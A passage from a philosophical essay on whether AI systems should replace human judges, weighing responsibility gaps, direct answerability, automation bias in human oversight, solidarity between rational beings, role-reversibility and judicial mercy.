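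A machine could make the choice without distress, but Danaher thinks this relieves people of the burden only if they do not then look for a human to blame for the machine's choice. He would also require that the machine be reliable and deal with the competing values, and that people not delegate so much that they lose their own capacity for moral choice.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating may be blameless even when every possible allocation would be blameworthy. He also doubts that we should hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice.

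Even if Danaher is right about ventilators, his argument doesn't apply to Sparrow's aircraft, because accepting a surrender may be inconvenient but doesn't require failing in some equally serious duty. Most sentencing decisions aren't tragic in Danaher's sense either, since a judge who gives a fraudster the sentence he deserves hasn't failed in any duty to him.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) make an argument that does cover the aircraft. They think it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, which gives us a pro tanto reason to prefer machines where the risk of wrongdoing is high. If a pilot had bombed the soldiers, he would have become a war criminal. When the aircraft does it, the soldiers still die, but nobody has to live as their murderer. The argument has some merit, since most parents would be glad that their son had never been in a position to commit an atrocity.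 However, the benefit goes to people who might have done wrong. The victims get nothing from it and may lose the chance of an answer, so it seems a weak reason to set against their claim to one.

Peter Königs argues that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps, but that we need not consider them a problem. Champagne replies, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody. Champagne is right if a gap is by definition a harm for which someone *should* be responsible. But this definition settles only how to use the word. It leaves open which harms require a responsible person, and in what sense of "responsible".

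The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) separates blame from answerability, and suggests that having nobody to blame may not be so bad in some areas. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there is no gap in culpability, but there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. In this debate, "accountability" often means giving an account of what happened, which is close to answerability, and "active responsibility" means looking ahead to prevent harm. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to older disputes about the place of reactive attitudes, such as resentment, in a theory of responsibility. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, it is natural to look for a culprit, and to be alarmed or relieved when there is none. Nobody made a mistake in the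 second man's case, so he is not looking for a culprit.

### Who answers to this defendant

Suppose a machine sentences a man to eighteen months, and that is the right sentence. He has not been wrongfully harmed, so there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But no one has the *direct answerability* that Tasioulas values in a human judge, who answers to one defendant for one verdict. The people who designed and installed the machine have only *distant answerability*, for the system as a whole. Susienka also thinks that a correct decision can leave a moral gap.

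Even if the distant kind of responsibility is in good order, the closer kind may still matter because it lets the man challenge the reasons for his own sentence. If he asks the minister why he received eighteen months, the minister can say that the machine's sentences are as sound as any judge's. This gives him a reason to trust the sentence but tells him nothing about his own case. A judge might say, "You went on taking the money after your employer warned you." If he replies that the warning never reached him, she must defend what she said or withdraw it, and she cannot defend it by pointing to how well she has judged other people.

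The warning may also appear in the machine's written reasons, which he can dispute on appeal. If a human judge hears the appeal, reads the file and upholds the sentence, he then has someone who answers to him directly. A country could therefore use machine judges and still give defendants who appeal a person who answers to them. This would satisfy part of Tasioulas's concern, though defendants who never appeal would have only the minister's answer.

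Human justice also sometimes lacks direct answerability. When a statute fixes the sentence for a crime, the judge can say only that the law left her no choice, and the legislators who passed it had never heard of the defendant. Many people dislike mandatory sentences partly for this reason, but few think that every mandatory sentence wrongs the person who receives it. Hardly anyone wants a personal answer for an automatic speeding fine. Direct answerability seems valuable, and more so when more is at stake, but these examples make it hard to claim that officials always owe it to us. Tasioulas leaves open to what extent better decisions could outweigh it.

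### Putting a human in charge of the machine

A common remedy is to have a person approve or reject what the machine decides. Matthias thought this often defeated the purpose of using the machine. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. In other cases the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast for her to follow.

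Sparrow made similar predictions about war. Human approval takes time and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, so armies will be under pressure to let their weapons fire without approval. He also notes that a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a screen where software has labelled each object as friend or foe. If the software labels the surrendering soldiers as a threat and she approves the attack, we have to ask who is responsible for the label.

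Courts have more time than fighter pilots to check a machine's output, but people also tend to defer to machines to save effort, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look more legitimate than they are.

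Later experiments support his first conclusion. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job applicants. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI's advice favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases.

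Neither study tested judges, who may be harder to sway. A 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues came closer to a court setting by asking people to judge whether defendants were guilty. Incorrect advice from a supposed AI system made their judgments less accurate, especially if they saw it before making up their own minds. This suggests a human overseer should reach her own view first. Better machines will not necessarily make oversight easier, because someone who has rightly accepted a machine's advice two hundred times has little reason to read the next file closely.

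An overseer who cannot correct the machine may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers. Danaher cites her point that users of automated driving systems may get the blame even though they had no say in the design.

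In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars, with a safety driver behind the wheel, killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little to keep its operators from becoming complacent when the car drives itself.

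The ministry could create a similar position in the second court by hiring an official to sign forty of the machine's sentences a day. If the machine overlooked a letter about a sick mother, the defendant would probably blame the official, who could have read the file, even though the ministry had given her only ten minutes for it. If the sentence was correct and he asked her to explain it, she could only repeat the machine's reasons. Her signature makes her answerable for signing, but to be answerable for the sentence itself she would have to read the file, hear the defendant, form her own view before seeing the machine's, and be free to impose a different sentence. This would take her about as long as judging the case without the machine, though the machine might still catch some of her mistakes.

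## Solidarity between rational beings

An official who read the file, heard the defendant and formed her own view would be answerable for the sentence. Some philosophers think the defendant would also benefit from facing a being of his own kind, when each can recognise the other as such, and that this benefit has little to do with whom he can question afterwards. Tasioulas calls the bond between them solidarity.

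### An unusual use of the word

*Solidarity* here means the bond between people who recognise each other as beings of the same kind and treat each other accordingly. The word more often describes a group with a common cause. For example, dockers who refuse to unload a ship because its crew is on strike take the crew's side against the shipowner. A court cannot need this kind of solidarity, because a judge must not take the defendant's side in that way.

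In *Solidarity and the Root of the Ethical*, the philosopher David Wiggins (2008) traces the word "solidarity" to Roman law, under which two people who borrow money *in solido* are each liable for the whole debt. Wiggins thinks that every human being may likewise expect something, in full, from every other. It has to be modest, because most human beings are strangers to one another and can't expect what the three musketeers expect of one another.

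Wiggins also distinguishes solidarity from benevolence, the wish for other people's happiness. He quotes Chateaubriand's mockery of the men who governed France during the Revolution, who wept over children's games and had their neighbours beheaded for the greater happiness of the human race. A person who cares only about total happiness can do this sincerely, since each victim counts as one among millions. Solidarity is a concern for each person that such totals do not diminish. It must also be mutual, unlike charity, which we can show to a stray dog whether or not it recognises us as anything.

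Empathy means entering imaginatively into what someone else feels. A judge can treat a swindler as her equal without feeling what he feels, and the swindler may have had plenty of empathy for the pensioners he robbed. The theologian Rowan Williams, in a lecture summarised in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Empathy and Ethics*, calls the idea that empathy is the key to ethics a "risky half-truth", partly because we may reduce a stranger's experience to what we can cope with. So proof that a machine feels nothing would not by itself rule out solidarity with it.

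### Two people reading the same law

Tasioulas's chapter on the rule of law calls the bond *reciprocity*. He means the mutual recognition and exercise of rational autonomy by decision-makers and the people they make decisions about, not an exchange of favours. The idea comes partly from the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and John Finnis.

Suppose a trader reads the law on fraud and decides not to backdate an invoice. Two years later a customer accuses him of fraud, and a judge reads the same law to decide whether he committed it. Both the trader and the judge must understand a standard and let it guide them. The trader relied on officials to apply the law he had read, and the judge treats him as someone who was able to follow it. At the trial he can argue that he obeyed the law, and the judge can show in her reasons that she considered his argument.

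Tasioulas finds this reciprocity at two levels. At the cosmopolitan level, human beings are trying to act on genuine reasons, including those the law gives them. At the political level, members of one community do so under the law they share. A tourist on trial abroad shares only the cosmopolitan bond with his judge. Tasioulas thinks juries extend the political bond because they let citizens with no legal training judge one another.

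In his 2023 lecture he used the word "solidarity" instead. The sentence that Daniel Susskind quotes says that judge and judged "both possess, and have the opportunity to exercise, their rational natures". In steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A human judge and the person she judges both have a rational nature.
2. In judging and answering under a common law, both exercise that nature and can recognise it in each other.
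3. This mutual recognition is valuable in itself, whatever the verdict.
4. A judge without a rational nature cannot take part in it.
5. AI systems have no rational nature of this kind.
6. So something valuable is lost when an AI system replaces a human judge, even if its verdicts are just as good.

The argument gives a reason that concerns how a decision is made rather than its outcome, and other reasons can outweigh it. Tasioulas adds that the value of this solidarity shrinks, and may vanish, if a court's decisions regularly depart from the law or the law itself is grossly unjust. A black South African convicted under the apartheid pass laws had little reason to be grateful for a courteous magistrate's recognition.

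### The free doctor and the slave doctor

Tasioulas opens his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, hurry from one patient to the next. They neither explain the illness nor listen to the patient's account of it, and they prescribe remedies learned by trial and error with the confidence of a tyrant. A free doctor treats free people. He traces the disease to its origin, talks with the patient and the patient's friends, learns from them as well as teaching them, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should begin with preambles explaining their purpose, so that they persuade citizens as well as command them.

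Plato's speaker says that the slave doctor's method makes patients more hostile, which is a point about results. But even if both doctors cured equally many people and nobody was hostile, only the free doctor's patient would have taken part in his own cure. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor, who learned by trial and error and by copying free doctors, to a machine learning system trained on vast amounts of data.

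Both doctors are human, so the comparison is an awkward argument for keeping machines out. Tasioulas accepts this, and says that the slave doctor fails to exercise and respect rational autonomy, whereas a machine is unable to. But a language model today will explain a diagnosis for as long as the patient likes, ask about symptoms and change its advice when she mentions a new one. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient may behave more like Plato's slave doctor than the model does. If the model still offers no real partnership, the reason must be something other than the explaining and listening that Plato describes, such as its lack of any commitment to the patient's health.

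Medicine also shows that the argument may apply to only a narrow set of decisions. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suggests that accuracy may be all-important in diagnosing cancer, so it hardly matters whether a person or a machine does it. But he thinks that using a robot judge for sentencing would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if the robot were less biased. This fits his use of Plato, because reading a scan is not a partnership with anyone. Deciding whether to have chemotherapy can be a partnership, since the patient has to weigh extra months of life against months of sickness. A hospital that took solidarity seriously might let a machine read the scan and make sure that a person was there to discuss treatment with the patient.

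### Calling someone to answer

A criminal trial can involve a conversation like the free doctor's. In *The Trial on Trial* (2007), the philosopher Antony Duff and his co-authors argue that a trial is valuable as a way of calling someone to account, as well as of finding out whether he is guilty. The court accuses the defendant of a wrong that concerns the whole community and asks him to answer the charge. If the prosecution proves it, he must answer for what he did.

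Courts in many countries will not try a man accused of robbery if he is too ill to follow what anyone in court is saying, even if a camera filmed the whole robbery. This would be puzzling if a trial were only a method of discovering the truth, because his lawyers could manage without him. Duff's theory gives a reason that does not depend on the risk of a mistake. The man cannot answer the charge, so it makes no sense to call him to answer it.

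Perhaps the court must also be able to play its part, but on Duff's view the call to account comes from the political community, and a judge speaks on its behalf. The community can accuse people by letter, and it could presumably let a machine read out the charge, as long as citizens stood behind it. Without them, the machine might be no different from an alarm clock that plays a recording of "You're late", which does not call anyone to account.

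Listening is harder to hand over to a machine. If the man in the second court explains that he took the money to pay for his mother's care, no one in the community that demanded an answer has heard him, even if the machine gives his explanation exactly the weight it deserves. It is as if a friend demanded an explanation and then left the room. The argument from solidarity seems most convincing here, but it supports having a human listener, who need not decide the sentence.

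Job applicants know something of this experience. Tasioulas quotes a newspaper report about Harry, a 24-year-old who had spent four months looking for work in shops and was completing four or five automated tests a week. The rejections often came instantly. Some suppliers of these systems offer to delay the rejection email, presumably so that applicants will think a person spent time on their application. The delay would be pointless if applicants didn't care whether a person had considered them, but that doesn't show that employers owe them a person's consideration.

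### Martians again

Tasioulas's argument is ambiguous about what solidarity rests on. In 2019 he described it as human beings recognising one another as fellow human beings, but in 2023 he based it on the rational natures of judge and judged. The difference has never mattered in court, because every judge has been human. But a rational machine or alien would share the judged person's rational nature without being a fellow human.

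If rational nature is the basis, the argument applies to any rational being, human or not. The rational Martian could sit in the first court under this argument, as under Kant's, and so could a machine with rational autonomy. Tasioulas seems willing to accept something like this. He wrote in 2019 that if machines came close to our general capacity for rational autonomy, there would be a case for giving them a comparable moral status, with rights and responsibilities. It is still unclear whether any machine can step back from its ends and revise them. On this reading, the second man has a complaint only while the fifth premise is true.

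If solidarity is based on human nature, no machine will ever qualify, but anyone who holds this view has to explain why species matters. Suppose a defendant asks for a judge of his own race. We would refuse even if such a judge were just as fair, because race has nothing to do with being fit to judge. A defendant who asks for a judge of his own species has to show that his request is different.

### What a shared human nature does

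Tasioulas looks for help in a passage by Wiggins, in which he finds three roles for a shared human nature.

The first concerns interpretation. Having the same kind of body and living the same kind of life helps us understand each other. A judge who has been bitterly cold can see why a homeless man broke into a heated warehouse. Tasioulas uses this point against people who say that a human judge's mind is as opaque as an algorithm. It is a good point, but much of it concerns results, because the judge's understanding helps her reach the right sentence, and we are assuming that the machine reaches it too. Even on that assumption, the defendant can still understand a human judge better. He can guess what might influence her and speak to it, as he would with anyone else, whereas he may have no idea what would influence the machine's decision.

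The second role is ethical. Wiggins thinks that our shared nature is a precondition of the solidarity that makes us condemn treating "one of us" as a mere thing or tool. In his 2008 lecture he explains this with the French philosopher Simone Weil's remark that we step aside for a passer-by differently from how we step aside for a billboard. Another person's presence affects how we move before we think about it. Wiggins believes that this recognition of other people underlies our horror at murder and betrayal, and that anyone who means to kill has to suppress it.

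But the solidarity Wiggins describes consists mostly of prohibitions. We owe it to every human being not to attack them without provocation or take away what their life depends on, to make amends if we have done so, and to give strangers safe conduct and hospitality. He says this is more or less all we owe people simply as human beings. A human judge is not on the list, and it is hard to see how a duty to provide one would follow from it. The ministry that gave the second man a careful hearing by machine did not treat him as a billboard. Wiggins also thinks people have further duties to their family, city and nation, so a claim to a human judge might fit better among what fellow citizens owe one another, at Tasioulas's political level.

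Tasioulas calls the third role metaphysical. Wiggins asks, "What on earth could a person, as a person, be for?" A kettle has a purpose that its maker gave it, but people find themselves in the world and have to decide what to do there. This describes rational autonomy, and it would be just as true of a Martian. None of the three roles, then, explains why being human should matter apart from what human beings can do.

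### The human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied that anyone has to give that explanation. He defended our special concern for human beings in his lecture *The Human Prejudice*. According to a description quoted in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that people who compare this concern to racism or sexism are projecting human attitudes onto the universe. Grau (2016) sets out his argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

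If we hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, we don't ask for a further reason to send help. Critics say we need one, and people usually cite our capacity for language, reason or culture. Williams asks what makes those capacities valuable. Nothing in the universe makes speech more valuable than the remarkable things that insects can do. Speech is valuable because it matters to us, and being human matters to us too. So a philosopher who replaces "human" with "rational" is appealing to another thing that people care about, which is no firmer a foundation.

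Williams also observed that when racists try to justify themselves, they usually make claims about intelligence or character that turn out to be excuses, whereas people who say "It's a human being" don't normally rely on any such claim. He accepted that this doesn't prove their attitude innocent.

He then imagined aliens who are wiser and better than us, and who think the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. People who value only impartial qualities might have to co-operate. Others could resist out of loyalty to their own kind, much as a small nation resists a powerful neighbour that wants to absorb it. This example resembles the second court more than the fire does, because the aliens would presumably run their courts very well.

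*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* calls the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu's reply the most thorough attack on Williams. Savulescu argues that species membership depends on who can breed with whom or on some genetic structure, both of which are morally arbitrary. He thinks we would probably not care if we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon. We also let some patients with severe brain damage die, which suggests to him that we value being a person rather than being human. He and Peter Singer also dispute Williams's claim that an impartial observer who took on all the world's suffering would want to destroy the planet, since such an observer could take account of happiness too.

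Grau answers that Savulescu has the wrong concept of a human being. The relevant concept is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours. Other practices suggest that we value more than the abilities of persons. For example, we do not eat our dead, although they can't reason.

This is a reasonable defence of Williams, but it makes him less useful to the second man. If our silicon neighbours count as human because they grew up with us, fall in love and fear death, the everyday concept depends on sharing a life and not on chemistry. A machine that came to share enough of such a life might also count. In the fuller description of his lecture, quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), Williams says that we should consider "who might belong with 'us'", which leaves the membership open. No present machine is a serious candidate,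 but again the obstacle might not last.

Loyalty to human beings is also a reason to care for them, but it doesn't obviously require that humans do the caring. If the ministry set up the second court so that thousands of people would no longer wait years for a trial, it acted out of concern for human beings. The alien story comes closer to giving a reason for humans to do the caring, since people resist government by outsiders in that story. But the aliens would impose themselves on us, whereas the citizens of this country built the second court and can close it.

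Williams knew that appeals to ethnic loyalty often come with lies and violence. Loyalty is also uncomfortable to bring into a courtroom, because courts exist partly to stop people from favouring their own. Several Caribbean countries send their final appeals to the Privy Council in London. Critics say that a self-governing country should have its own highest court and that the judges are remote from the societies whose cases they decide. These may be good objections, but nobody thinks the judges' nationality prevents them from recognising a Jamaican or a Trinidadian as a fellow rational being. It seems better, then, to base solidarity on rational nature and to treat being human as the best sign of it we currently have.

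### Courts as they are

This recognition can be hard to see in a busy magistrates' court. A magistrate may hear thirty cases before lunch and mispronounce the defendants' names, while the lawyers talk about the defendants as if they weren't there. So if solidarity is the first man's advantage, he may never have received it.

Tasioulas expects this objection and replies that his argument does not depend only on judges who live up to the ideal. We can intelligibly hope for recognition from a human judge but not from an AI system, he says, and hope is a virtue.

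The possibility of recognition helps people less when recognition is unlikely. If a state gives its magistrates four minutes for each case, defendants will hardly ever be recognized, and the government may find it cheaper to offer them the hope of it than to hire more magistrates. But because a magistrate is able to give recognition, people have grounds for complaint when she doesn't. A defendant can say that his magistrate should have listened, and voters can demand that magistrates have time to listen. Nobody can reproach a machine for failing to give recognition, because it was never able to. The grounds for complaint are therefore a reason to value even failing human courts, provided that somebody is trying to improve them.

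In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, raises the harder case of juries. They give no reasons, she points out, and nobody can check whether they followed their instructions. She concludes that jury decisions lack explainability and reciprocity, yet people accept them. The problem with automated decisions, she suggests, may be that they lack the whole human and moral framework of justice. Tasioulas sees juries as support for his own view. In an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says that people value trial by their peers even if experts would reach better decisions.

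They disagree about juries because they expect different things of reciprocity. A jury cannot provide it if the court must give its reasons, but each juror provides it if all it requires is that people who live under the same law listen to the defendant and judge him by it. The second idea fits better with why people seem to value juries, and with the thought that the defendant is owed a listener. Juries also help test the argument, because jurors do not explain their verdict or have to answer for it. If a jury trial still gives the defendant something valuable that a machine could not, it could plausibly be called solidarity. But some people value juries for other reasons, such as making it harder for a government to imprison its opponents, which is a reason about results.

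Stern also asks about countries where politicians pressure judges. A judge's written reasons there may leave out some of what led to her decision, even if she means well, and a machine might have advantages. The machine would not necessarily be independent, because governments and companies can influence how engineers design and train it. But a defendant who suspects that the ministry has already called his judge can't hope for much recognition from her.

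### The view from the dock

Even in a good court, a convicted man may find it insulting to hear that he shares a bond with the judge, who is about to send him to prison and then go home. The philosopher Philippa Foot, whose idea of solidarity Wiggins develops, thought that solidarity forbids us, in some sense, to "come out against" one another, and passing sentence on someone looks very much like doing that.

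Foot was thinking of people who would sacrifice one person for the good of many, and a deserved sentence is not a sacrifice of that kind. Solidarity, as Tasioulas uses the word, doesn't involve warmth either. He describes punishment as a tribute to a person's rational agency, one we don't give to small children or animals. A court that ordered the man to be retrained, like a dog that bites, might be gentler with him but treat him less as an equal. So even if he loathes his judge, she can still have given him the recognition that one rational being owes another.

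But the argument was about mutual recognition, which some defendants do not want. When Parliament's court tried Charles I in 1649, he refused to plead and kept asking by what authority it had brought him there. The court treated his refusal as a confession and sentenced him to death. Everyone involved was reasoning, but it would be strange to say that the king and his judges shared a valuable bond. A teenager who stares at the floor throughout his trial takes even less part than Charles did. If solidarity requires both sides to take part, many trials by human judges lack it. If the judge's recognition is enough, the argument from solidarity is hard to distinguish from the argument that the court owes the defendant respect.

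The second man might gladly have taken part. He had things to say about his mother and the money, and he would have liked to say them to someone who could understand what they meant. The machine court deprived him of that chance, which seems a real loss even though his sentence was right. But this does not mean anybody wronged him. Tasioulas himself lists solidarity and mercy among the important values that we have no right to.

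## Role reversal and mercy: judges who are subject to the same law

If the judge in the first court falsified her expenses, the police could charge her with fraud, and a colleague could send her to prison under the same law she applied to the first man. Nobody could do that to the machine in the second court. Two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, think this difference is a reason to keep human judges for some decisions. Under the condition they call *role-reversibility*, anyone who judges others must be someone whom others could judge under the same rules.

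### Anyone might be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the usual case for human judges, that people catch errors which machines miss, to wear thin as the technology improves. They want an argument that would outlast it, and theirs has two premises:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be exposed to the same kind of judgment and its effects.
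2. A machine is not exposed to them.
3. So people should keep some kinds of judging, even if machines do it better.

The first premise comes from an idea of self-government. Frank Pasquale's 2019 review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes the article's account of it. The judge should be able to say that her decision reflects limits "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that someone else happens to have to answer to them this time. The defendant should be able to say that judging is something citizens do for themselves, and that someone else happens to be doing it this time. A defendant judged by a machine can say that his fellow citizens chose it, but not that it is doing a job that might have fallen to him.

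Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it doesn't improve accuracy, which makes it a process reason. They also say decision-makers need it to take the process seriously. That claim is partly about results. If judges who could go to prison themselves think harder before sending others there, their sentences should be better. But we are assuming that the machine's sentences are just as good, so only the claim about intrinsic value helps the second man.

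Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors are ordinary citizens who hear a case and go home, and in other circumstances the defendant could have been on the jury and one of them on trial. They admit that this possible role reversal was not, in any strong sense, why juries came into being, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is one of the best reasons to keep it. In their view, it matters more that jurors respond to the task as human beings than that they have the folk wisdom they are often praised for, or know right from wrong better than officials do. By responding this way, jurors acknowledge the toll judgment takes on people, even if a judge would have reached the same verdict.

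The argument applies less well to professional judges. After twenty years on the bench, a judge may treat sentencing as office work, and she is very unlikely ever to stand trial herself. If the jury is the model, the first man got only a weaker form of what twelve citizens might have given him.

### Robot defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson playfully add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors "when it incorporates robo-defendants". The remark shows that they would object even to a machine that reasoned perfectly if it could never be a defendant itself.

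Kant's argument would let a rational Martian sit as a judge, and so would the argument from solidarity if its basis is rational nature. Role-reversibility might not, because it requires judge and judged to both be vulnerable to the law, and a shared capacity for reason does not guarantee that. Suppose the Martian lives for a million years and spends most of them asleep in a small room. He can follow any argument about an eighteen-month prison sentence, but he has no reason to dread serving one. A king whom the law exempts from the power of his own courts would also fail the test, although he is as human and as rational as his subjects.

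Pasquale likewise argues that machines cannot experience, as a person would, the boredom and violence of prison, the need that follows losing benefits, or the shame of being liable for drunk driving. So if punishing a robot defendant would be only for show, as Véliz thinks, the robot would not satisfy the test. But if someone built a robot that dreaded confinement, and courts could confine it for fraud, the argument would give no reason to bar it from being a judge.

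### When the roles cannot be reversed

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that there should be a meaningful sense in which the roles "could always be inverted". Taken literally, this would rule out some ordinary trials.

In England only a woman can commit the offence of infanticide, which covers a mother who kills her baby while the balance of her mind is disturbed after the birth. A male judge will never face that charge, yet nobody thinks this bars him from trying it. The natural reply is that he is subject to the criminal law as a whole, but this makes the condition that judges be subject to the same law very easy to meet. Anatole France mocked the "majestic equality" of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A judge with a house and a pension is only formally exposed to that law. Formal exposure does little for the homeless man in front of her, but if the exposure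 has to be real, human judges lack it for many of the crimes they try.

A foreign defendant raises a different problem. A tourist on trial for shoplifting did not vote for the law and cannot serve on a jury in that country, so the judge can't truthfully tell him that the law reflects limits "we" have imposed on ourselves. She could be tried in his country if she stole something there on holiday, which is a kind of role reversal. But this has nothing to do with self-government, since it would be true even if his country were a dictatorship.

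A thirteen-year-old in a youth court cannot trade places with his fifty-year-old judge, since he is too young to judge anyone and she will never be thirteen again. It seems fair to answer that each can occupy both positions over a lifetime, because she was once a child and he may be a juror in a few years. But the boy probably cares most that she remembers being thirteen, which has more to do with what she understands than with which laws apply to her.

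These cases support a looser condition than role reversal, roughly that a judge should live under a law of this kind and be able to suffer under it. Present machines fail even this condition. But people meet it to different degrees, so it is hard to use it to separate all human judges from machines.

### A means or an end

When two children share a cake, a parent can let one cut it and the other choose. People value this rule only because it produces equal slices even when the child who cuts is greedy. A machine that cut cakes exactly in half would make the rule unnecessary.

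In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) thinks of role-reversibility in much this way, as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and argues that AI judges may achieve those ends without it. Restraint in the use of power is a plausible example of such an end. A judge who might one day face the law herself has a motive not to make it savage, whereas a machine has no desire for power and may not need that motive. Role-reversibility could then be necessary only while the judges are human. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes more generally that a new technology can separate a formal ideal from the ends it used to serve, so we have to examine the two independently. He still opposes AI judges, because he thinks their decisions lack a normative rationale.

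Restraint may not be so easy to secure, because the people who control the machine can have all the appetites it lacks. But they can also be subject to its rulings. If the ministers and members of parliament who set up the second court go before it like anyone else, they have the same motive to keep the law mild as the human judge has.

Some philosophers go further and use equality to argue for machines. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) draw on relational theories, which understand freedom and equality as the absence of domination and hierarchy among people. A human judge is a citizen with discretion over another citizen's liberty. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated systems can remove the need for that discretion and so realise the rule of law more completely, though they acknowledge that relational theories can be understood differently. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson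 could answer that there is little hierarchy when anyone may hold either position. That answer fits jurors, who serve for one trial, better than it fits a judge who holds her post until she retires.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply depends on two premises, that role-reversibility matters only as a means to further ends and that machines can achieve all of those ends. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson denied the first in 2019. Their second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), which the same journal published on the same day as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, gives grounds for denying the other. In it, they trace role-reversibility through the philosophy of criminal justice from Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca, and argue that it facilitates mercy, which a humane legal system needs and which is impossible to automate "even in principle".

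If role-reversibility matters because it leads to mercy, as the new argument holds, then it is a means after all, and the argument depends mostly on mercy. The argument also requires that nobody could ever automate mercy. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture that Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026, says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice. If it is merely harder, the argument may weaken over time in the same way as the one about errors.

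### Mercy as a gift

The lecture summary defines mercy as something undeserved, which legal rules cannot fully explain. This leads to an old puzzle. If a man deserves eighteen months, a judge who gives him twelve seems to be failing to do justice. If he deserves only twelve, she is giving him the correct sentence, not showing mercy.

Tasioulas's answer is that in many cases the reasons for and against a harsher sentence do not single out one exact punishment. Suppose any sentence between twelve and eighteen months would be justified for a certain fraud. A judge who chooses twelve is unjust to neither the offender nor the public, but she didn't have to choose it. Tasioulas describes her choice as "a kind of gift-giving", perhaps made in the hope that the offender has genuinely repented, and he thinks it is good that she can express her own values and character in it.

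This view makes mercy compatible with justice by limiting it to choices between equally justified sentences. It does not cover a governor who spares a murderer a plainly deserved life sentence, which many people would also call mercy. But it explains why a judge is entitled to show mercy. Kant thought the right to pardon was the most slippery of a sovereign's rights, and that a sovereign should not use it for crimes that subjects commit against one another, because leaving those crimes unpunished wrongs the victims. If twelve months is as well justified as eighteen, however, the judge can choose the shorter sentence without wronging the victim, because nobody is owed the extra six months.

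The first man did not receive such a gift, since he got eighteen months like the second. He only had a judge who might have given him less. Tasioulas sees value in a system that offers offenders this possibility, but it is a modest advantage for someone who still gets the longer sentence.

### Like cases

Suppose two more men come before the human court, guilty of the same fraud, with the same record and the same regrets. One judge gives the first man twelve months out of mercy, and her colleague gives the second eighteen. Tasioulas knows that some people value consistency most here and would prefer a machine because it can treat like cases alike.

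The man serving eighteen months is like the labourers in the New Testament parable who work all day in a vineyard and see the owner pay latecomers the same wage. The owner tells them that he has paid them what he promised and may be generous with his own money. The judge could similarly say that eighteen months was a just sentence. But she is using public power, not her own money, and we expect officials to have a reason for favouring one citizen over another.

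This suggests a dilemma. If the first judge had a good reason to be lenient, it applied equally to the second man. If she had none, her leniency was arbitrary and hard to distinguish from the noise that Sunstein complains about. I think the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a reason can support a choice without requiring it. A woman who leaves money to a hospice has a good reason to do so, but she doesn't wrong a lifeboat charity with an equally good claim. A judge can likewise respond to a man's plea for mercy without being required to, whereas noise comes from things like a late lunch or a lost football match.

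The comparison with private giving is limited, though, and role-reversibility carries a particular danger. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want judgment to involve the feeling of "there but for the grace of God", but people feel this most readily about those who resemble them. A judge can more easily picture herself as an accountant who panicked over a tax bill than as a teenager who stole a moped. If she shows mercy to those she can most easily imagine being, it will go mostly to people of her own background, and the teenager will have a much better complaint than the lifeboat charity. A country that valued merciful judges would have to check who was receiving their mercy.

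### A machine set to be lenient

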